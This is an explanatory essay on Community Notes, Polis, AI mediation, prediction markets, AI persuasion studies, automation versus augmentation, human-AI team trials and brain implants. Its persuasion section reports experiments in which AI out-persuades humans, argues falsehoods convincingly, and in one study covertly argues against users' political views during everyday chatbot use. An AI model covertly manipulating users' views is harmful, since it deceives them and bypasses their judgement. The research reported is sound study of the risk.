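Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes on X, though people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the company that runs X, reports that the daily number of notes shown has risen by 86%. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown, using only 22% of the ratings. Human writers remain useful, since 30%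 of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

In an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes written by its AI system with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. Yet X showed only 13% of them, against 18% of the human notes, partly because they often came late. The AI could start writing only after users had flagged a post. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, found that AI notes need about a third as many ratings as human notes for each success (304 instead of 908), but a verdict takes about as long (a median of 6.0 hours, against 6.3). AI has made notes easy to write, and the main limit is now volunteers' attention.

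Centralisation is also a risk when one company owns the network, sets the rules and writes half the notes. The company has published its AI writer's code, and the writer uses the same public interface as its competitors. Raters can reject bad notes, but they can only choose from those proposed. If one family of models has a blind spot, it will affect a large share of the notes. Several independent AI writers would make that less likely.

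### Polis and plurality

Polis is an open-source tool for finding agreement on opinions, roughly as Community Notes does on facts. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. Polis then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

It ranks the statements by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction when there are few votes. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a statement, it has 76% support overall, but its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher.

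Volunteers in Taiwan made Polis part of vTaiwan, a public consultation process set up after students occupied the legislature in 2014. Its best-known debate, in 2015, was about the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups supported statements about insurance, safety and fair treatment of all drivers.

Audrey Tang, who took part in vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, developed the idea behind it with the economist Glen Weyl in their book *Plurality* (2024). They use "plurality" to mean technology for cooperation across social differences. They reject both a future in which experts and AI plan everything and one in which individuals rely on markets and cryptography and need few shared institutions. Their examples range from brain-computer interfaces for communication to quadratic funding, a formula for sharing out public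 money.

Weyl and Tang regard difference as a resource. This makes statistical sense, because people in one group often share the same sources and make the same mistakes, so agreement between two groups is stronger evidence than the same number of votes from one. But tools that look for common ground also favour bland statements. A persecuted minority may need people to hear something that the majority hates, and these tools will rank it low. Plurality therefore can't replace legal rights or a free press.

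### AI mediation

A mediator can help people find wording they all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator they named the "Habermas machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed public policy.

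Each person privately wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election then chose the statement with the broadest support. Members criticised it, the AI revised it, and they voted on the result.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. A repeat of the exercise with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population had similar results.

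The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive, so the study does not show that AI outperforms professional mediators. The AI also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Whoever controls the AI mediator could tilt its drafts towards one side. Letting a group choose between drafts from several companies' models would reduce that power.

### Prediction markets

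Prediction markets reward people for being right. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 63 cents suggests a probability of about 63%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. In a study of five US presidential elections, Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz found that the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than the polls 74% of the time.

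This works badly in thin markets, those with few traders and little money. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, software always offers to trade, and a setting called b determines how much money it takes to move the price. Pushing the probability from p up to q costs:

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If b is $1,000, a manipulator who moves the price from 50% to 80% pays $916 for 1,386 contracts. If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth $693 on average, so the manipulator's average loss is $223, which is cheap for a misleading headline. If b is $1 million, the average loss is $223,000. Honest traders can also profit by pushing the price back, but only if they notice the change and think the market is worth their time.

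A single trader can distort prices even in a large prediction market. In 2012 one trader lost several million dollars betting that Mitt Romney would become president, and the bets kept the price of a Romney win on the exchange Intrade well above the price on a competing exchange. Nobody knows whether the trader meant to manipulate the market.

Commercial exchanges also have little reason to focus on questions of public importance. By late 2025, sport accounted for around nine-tenths of trading on Kalshi, a large American exchange. Games finish quickly and fans bet often, whereas a market on whether an AI safety rule works might take years to pay out. Public bodies or charities would probably have to subsidise such markets. Even with a subsidy, a market on human extinction wouldn't work, because traders who bet on it could never collect their winnings. Markets can still forecast warning signs,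 such as accidents or failed safety tests.

### Can these tools withstand AI persuasion?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

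| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

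In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, though, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

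Such experiments measure persuasion among people who have agreed to a long political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for general tasks for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation after the eight weeks.

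The secret campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the points in the table. On a broader three-question scale, the secret campaign had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

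Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the secret campaign never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the subject. The mentions were also short, and even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

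This is good news about one kind of attack, a quiet change to a popular chatbot's instructions. The topic was less divisive than most election issues, which probably made people easier to persuade. Even so, a shift of one point could decide a close election. The result is also weaker evidence about a company that trains a model to persuade or spends years gaining users' trust.

Community Notes offers little protection here, because it corrects public posts and chatbot conversations are private. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for political changes in the answers. Polis and Community Notes also need ways to keep one person from running thousands of AI accounts, preferably without making everyone reveal their identity. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its makers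 can decide which positions it will argue for. Having many independent providers would limit that power.

### What the tools have decided

Only Community Notes puts its results into effect automatically. When a note passes, it appears under the post, even if the post's author is powerful. But X's owner, Elon Musk, can change the rules. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, he said that governments and the media were gaming the system and that he would fix it. Because the code and data are public, outsiders have a good chance of detecting a rule change, but they can't prevent it.

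Taiwan's government acted on the Uber debate by creating rules for app-based taxis in 2016. Uber left in early 2017 after heavy fines, but returned within months by working with licensed car-hire companies. By 2018 vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, and more than 80% had led to some government action.

Even when a government acts on the results of a public consultation, little may change. In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a long dispute about online alcohol sales. They proposed card payments and collection at convenience stores to keep children from buying alcohol. The government put the ideas into a draft bill, but online sales stayed illegal for years afterwards. Officials never had to follow vTaiwan's results, and after 2018 they brought it fewer important questions.

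A later exercise had more influence. In 2024 Taiwan's government invited a random sample of citizens to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of celebrities. The 447 participants discussed what to do in small online groups, and AI helped to summarise their views. Within months Taiwan passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

Prediction markets have had less success with governments. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. The Habermas machine experiments were not tied to any official decision.

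Officials would find it harder to ignore a result if they had to answer it in public. On Join, Taiwan's official petition site, the responsible ministry must reply publicly to any proposal that gets 5,000 signatures, though it can reject the proposal.

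## AI that assists people instead of replacing them

Governments find it much harder to ignore people whose work, taxes or obedience they need than to set aside the results of a public consultation, because those people can strike, move away or refuse orders. Full automation would take that leverage away from most people, which is the main political reason to prefer augmentation. Augmentation may also make AI safer, since people who still do the work have a chance to notice the AI's mistakes.

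### Why being needed gives people power

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, assumes that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A state funded by taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A company that needs scarce engineers gives them high salaries and free meals. If AI can do all the work more cheaply, states and companies no longer need people to bring in money. If AI also does the policing and fighting, people lose most of their ability to affect who holds power.

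Drago and Laine compare this future to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Rulers who can sell oil or minerals don't need an educated population to tax. Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and its owners could make money without needing most other people.

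The comparison suggests that heavy government reliance on revenue from AI companies would be a warning sign. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that got a share as large as these oil revenues from AI companies would depend much less on taxing its citizens' wages.

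Laine's earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, adds that existing powers could become so entrenched that society loses its ability to change. Laine considers this a bigger worry than inequality between rich and poor.

### Is AI really like oil?

Some resource-rich countries treat their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw such concessions, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat that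 produced them.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and research cited by Drago and Laine found that countries with strong democracies before they discovered oil avoided the usual political damage. Drago and Laine respond that few countries are governed as well as Norway. A better response is that Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and staff the army after the discovery, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

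The resource curse is also in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They produce little, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and no democracy has yet had to support a population that is nearly all unemployed.

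The comparison also depends on competition. Oil makes its owners rich because it is scarce. If many companies offer similar AI, prices will fall and much of the benefit will go to customers, as it does with electricity. The curse is therefore most likely where a few companies control the best models, or where the chips and power stations they need stay scarce.

### Substitutes, complements and new tasks

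*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) also favours AI that assists people, on economic grounds. Brynjolfsson thinks too much work has gone into imitating people, the goal set by Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A machine that does what people already do can replace them, whereas one that does something new makes them more productive. A government could tax a fully automated economy and share out the proceeds, but the trap is that the recipients would be in a weak position if those in control later changed their minds.

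Power depends on knowledge as well as labour. No manager can know everything that a company's employees know, so companies have had to spread power among many people. Once a company has put that knowledge into software, it can own, copy and concentrate the knowledge.

Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and free time, but no modern medicine. His other example is Amazon, which built a new kind of bookshop instead of replacing the cashiers in an old one with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects to this example, questioning how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have. It calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested, and proposes asking instead why the owners of technology keep so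 much of the wealth it creates. The criticism of the Amazon example is fair, but a more democratic economy would still need some protection against a later government that no longer had to care what its citizens wanted, and Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power applies there too.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) makes the distinction more precise by treating production as a set of tasks, each of which can be done by either people or capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which always reduces labour's share of the value produced. New tasks in which people have an advantage raise that share.

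Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each receive an equal part of total income, and people do 60 of them, so labour's share is 60%. If machines take over ten of the people's tasks, labour's share falls to 50%. Total pay still rises if automation makes the economy more than 20% larger, since 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100. Ten new tasks for people would raise labour's share to only 60/110, or about 55%. It would take 25 new tasks to restore it to 60%.

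Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower American job growth in the three decades before their paper to faster automation, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Over a longer period, new tasks have been a major source of work. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The same paper distinguishes five kinds of technology.

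| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster | An electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | About the same |
| Makes machines better | A faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | About the same |
| Automates | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Lets less expert people do expert work | A blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose | May rise or fall |
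| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Keeping a person involved is not enough to protect their bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI headset that tells an untrained worker how to repair an aircraft, step by step. A person still does the repair, but the airline no longer has to pay for a mechanic's expertise. A tool that suggested tests to a trained mechanic and helped with rare faults would instead make that expertise more valuable. The same software can also serve either purpose. An assistant that helps cleaners plan their work is technically similar to the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

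The market may favour automation even when it is wasteful. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year, of which skilled workers get $40 million because nobody else can do their jobs. If automation cuts the total to $95 million and the workers' share to $25 million, the owners' income rises from $60 million to $70 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at well-paid work of this kind. They acknowledge that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation.

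### Designs that keep people in charge

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that developers could reach superintelligent abilities through many specialised services, without building one agent that pursues its own long-term goals. A translation service may need vast knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it has translated the text. In medical research, separate services could propose experiments, model cells and look for risks, while people choose the projects and approve the trials. Some services would build other services, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself.

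Drexler also claimed that general agents would offer "no compelling value", which has turned out to be wrong commercially. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had predicted demand for agents, because an AI that can act and gather information by itself will usually outperform one that waits for a person. Drexler's technical point that a system can be highly intelligent without having open-ended goals has held up better.

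Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines tool AI by three properties. Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary* lists them as autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). An auction bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, is very good at one thing. Systems that combine two are more useful and need more care. Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts.

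Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* sets two conditions for control. People must make the important decisions, and where a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

Nobody can give such a guarantee for a frontier model today. The boundary is also becoming hard to locate, because Anthropic's latest model, which can work through long proofs and search software for flaws, already has a good deal of all three properties. Tool AI is less decentralised than it sounds. Aguirre's plan relies on legal caps on computing power and strong restrictions on releasing powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

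Buterin prefers tools that follow the user's intentions closely and let the user correct them along the way. In *My techno-optimism*, he argued that frequent exchanges between a person and an AI give people less reason to hand over high-level planning. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces will eventually make those exchanges much faster.

In the last part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine say they want workers to have personal models, like those Drago's company is developing. An accountant could train a model on how they handle unusual cases and use it to take on more clients. The accountant would keep the income and pay tax on it.

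Using AI to assist an accountant instead of replacing them works only if the accountant owns the model. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that companies increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert work, and an employer could use a model that has learned an accountant's judgement to replace the accountant. Drago and Laine point out that price is also an obstacle, since an AI worker costing $20,000 a year would be cheap for a company but too expensive for most individuals.

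### Experiments with human-AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which tested AI far weaker than today's. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working with AI improved people's results by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. Teams did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

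Later trials with doctors had similar results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let a random half use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

In a trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system they had designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% accurate when they went first, compared with 75% when they used the usual reference materials. The AI alone scored 90%, although the differences between the AI and the teams could be due to chance. Better design helped the clinicians a lot, but there is no sign that the teams did better than the AI alone.

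Dividing the cases may work better than asking a person to check every AI answer. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used AI to sort mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the images and two read the riskiest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The radiologists found 29% more cancers than under the usual system of two readers, with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test AI without radiologists.

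Results for programmers have varied with the task. In an early experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, 95 programmers had to write a small web server, and those with an AI assistant took 56% less time. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed that it had made them 20% faster. METR's data from February 2026 suggested that developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the estimate ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

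The clearest recent comparison between AI and experts comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in October, in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. These figures do not measure how well the doctors would have done with the AI's help, and a simulation leaves out physical examination and much of the confusion of real consultations. But with gaps this large, it is harder to assume that a doctor's review improves the AI's diagnosis.

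### When a person still adds something

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A human reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability c and overrules a right answer with probability w. Then:

team accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

The reviewer improves on the AI only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × w. The table shows how many correct answers a reviewer who catches half of the AI's mistakes can overrule before doing more harm than good.

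| AI's accuracy | Largest share of correct answers the reviewer can overrule |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 83% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

As AI improves, the reviewer has to become extremely good at knowing when to accept its output unchanged. This would explain why, in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people made the results worse mainly where the AI outperformed them.

When some mistakes are catastrophic, decisions should be judged by the total harm from mistakes rather than by average accuracy. Suppose one AI decision in 1,000 would be a disaster, and a disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a good decision. A human reviewer who catches only one disaster in ten still prevents more harm than they cause if they block fewer than about one good decision in ten. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of weapons, power grids and the training of new AI models, even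 if they are slower and usually less accurate than the AI.

People also remain useful where AI supplies something they lack. Acemoglu and colleagues describe food-delivery workers with hearing impairments in China, who got worse reviews because the job involves phoning customers. When one platform added a tool that converts between speech and text, the gap in reviews closed, and these workers went on to outperform their colleagues.

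### Loss of skill

Reviewers may get worse at catching mistakes if they rely on AI too much. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

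An AI tool's design can affect how well people later perform without it. In a randomised experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

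Adults can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. AI users who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the AI write the code. Employers could reduce the loss by having staff regularly practise without AI, but they have little reason to pay for this if they expect to need fewer people.

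### Jobs and pay in 2026

Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off staff at successively higher levels. American data for 2026 fit the first step, but also fit other explanations. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. Most of the gap comes from people companies never hired.

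The report mentions AI as a possible cause, but interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) tries to separate these causes using payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for company-wide shocks. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. This is better evidence that AI is one of the causes, though it does not show how much of the 1.5 million gap AI explains.

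Labour's share of income is also at a record low. The *International Business Times* reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But labour's share has been falling for two decades in many countries, so much of the decline came before AI could do office work. High profits at AI and chip companies would also reduce labour's share, even if AI replaced no workers.

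### When AI does better alone

If AI alone outperforms a person with AI, a company that keeps the person pays more for worse results. In chess, the human contribution has already shrunk. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Today's best chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

Drexler expects competition to remove people from fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, but not from strategic ones. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader can choose one quickly if necessary. This is plausible for generals and chief executives, but it does not help their staff. If only the people at the top still make decisions and AI does everything below them, the result is close to what the critics of centralised control fear most.

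Drago and Laine accept that augmentation won't last forever. They want to keep people useful for longer, so that more of them can acquire a stake in the AI economy and governments have time to adapt. In 2025 they estimated that AI was almost seven years away from handling software tasks that take a person a month. AI has improved faster than the trend they relied on, so there is probably less time than they thought.

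Governments could use taxes to prolong the period in which AI assists workers instead of replacing them. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at about 25–34% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 before tax and an AI system that does the same job costs $110,000. With taxes of 30% and 5%, the company pays $130,000 for the worker and $115,500 for the AI, so it automates the job even though the AI costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would reverse that decision, but they wouldn't prevent automation when AI is much cheaper than the worker. If the AI cost $10,000, it would have to be taxed at more than 900% to make even an untaxed worker competitive.

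Public purchasing is less dependent on price. American governments fund 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health spending and 92% of school spending, so they could insist on tools that support nurses and teachers. Payments and penalties under a 2009 law helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. Liability rules could also favour such tools. Aguirre proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three of his properties, and giving safer tools some protection from lawsuits.

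Laws can also reserve decisions for people regardless of the drawbacks. Drago and Laine would ban AI from owning assets or shares and from serving as a company executive or director. But a human director who approves everything the AI suggests would satisfy such a rule without deciding anything. The people making reserved decisions need enough time, skill and independent information to refuse the AI's suggestions. Countries may also drop such rules if they think their rivals gain from ignoring them.

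### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about which decisions people should keep making. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

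Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI govern society differs from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

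Amodei's distinction is similar to Drexler's. It is reasonable for a single task but less clear for many tasks together. If AI assesses benefit claims, approves loans, decides where to send the police and drafts new laws, it does much of the work of governing, even though each step looks like a task. People could lose their influence this way without anyone deciding to hand it over. Altman and Wang can also easily state their position while their companies develop AI that can replace workers, and neither they nor Amodei had to name the decisions that their own companies would never automate.

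## Enhancing human abilities directly

A law that reserves decisions for people does not make them better at deciding, and AI keeps improving while human abilities stay roughly the same. Some writers therefore propose changing people so that they can keep pace with AI, by methods that range from putting electrodes in the brain to choosing the genes of future children.

### Merging with AI

Buterin sets out a sequence that starts with tool AI. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the feedback between people and AI. Eventually, superintelligence would be a closely coupled combination of machines and people.

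He thinks something this radical is necessary because people using tools with their hands could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He also thinks only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from building one. According to FXStreet (2023), he expects brain-computer interfaces to cut the time a person and a machine take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds, and so preserve "meaningful agency" for humans. He also hopes people could use them to share thoughts and intentions with one another in more detail. Vance, in *The Merge*, reports that Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to merge.

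For a healthy person, the plan works only if an interface can carry more information than their voice, hands and eyes already do.

### How a brain implant works

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) describes an implant in a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It had left him paralysed and unable to speak clearly. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to talk, the electrodes pick up electrical pulses from the neurons there. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000, and a computer can read the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on the one he had before his illness.

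A device writes to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes, which makes nearby nerve cells fire. Cochlear implants do this to the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulation eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose single implant both stimulates the brain as therapy and lets the patient control a computer. Its maker, Cortec, believes this is a world first.

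No device can put a sentence or a plan directly into someone's mind, because nobody knows which neurons would have to fire. A person with today's best implant still has to read or hear the AI's answers.

### Speed compared with speech and typing

The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. In tests, the system got more than 99% of words right at 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% at 50 words per minute when he mouthed the words silently. In daily use, 53% of his sentences were completely right the first time. Someone had to spend about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment.

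Neuralink announced a faster result in October 2026. One participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company has not published a full paper or explained what kind of task the participant did. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people type by attempting finger movements. One participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

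A rough conversion makes it possible to compare these speeds as rates of information. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess. At five letters per word:

bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60

The table's figures for conversation and smartphones come from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The conversion does not account for errors.

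| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week | 75 | 6 |
| Card and colleagues' speech implant, home use | 56 | 5 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing by attempted finger movements | 22 | 2 |

These implants are a large improvement for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person who used one instead of talking would communicate less than half as fast. Cursor control is also slower. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per second, while Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 for an ordinary mouse.

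Better hardware may not solve this. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but that is a benchmark of the device, not of how fast a patient communicates. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people express only about ten bits per second in tasks as different as typing, video games and memory contests. If people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they move their mouth or fingers, extra electrodes will do little for a healthy user. An interface might still pick up things people find hard to put into words, such as a half-formed image, but nobody has shown that this would help them supervise an AI.

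The technology is also at an early stage medically. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that Neuralink has put implants in more than 30 people and received permission in November for a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval for sale. About 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month, according to the trade report 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). In March, Chinese regulators approved a system that lets people with certain spinal injuries grasp objects with an air-powered glove, and doctors have since written 12 prescriptions for it. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are small and long-term monitoring is incomplete, and warns against treating any design as generally safe. Regulators will probably demand much better evidence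 before they let surgeons put implants in healthy people.

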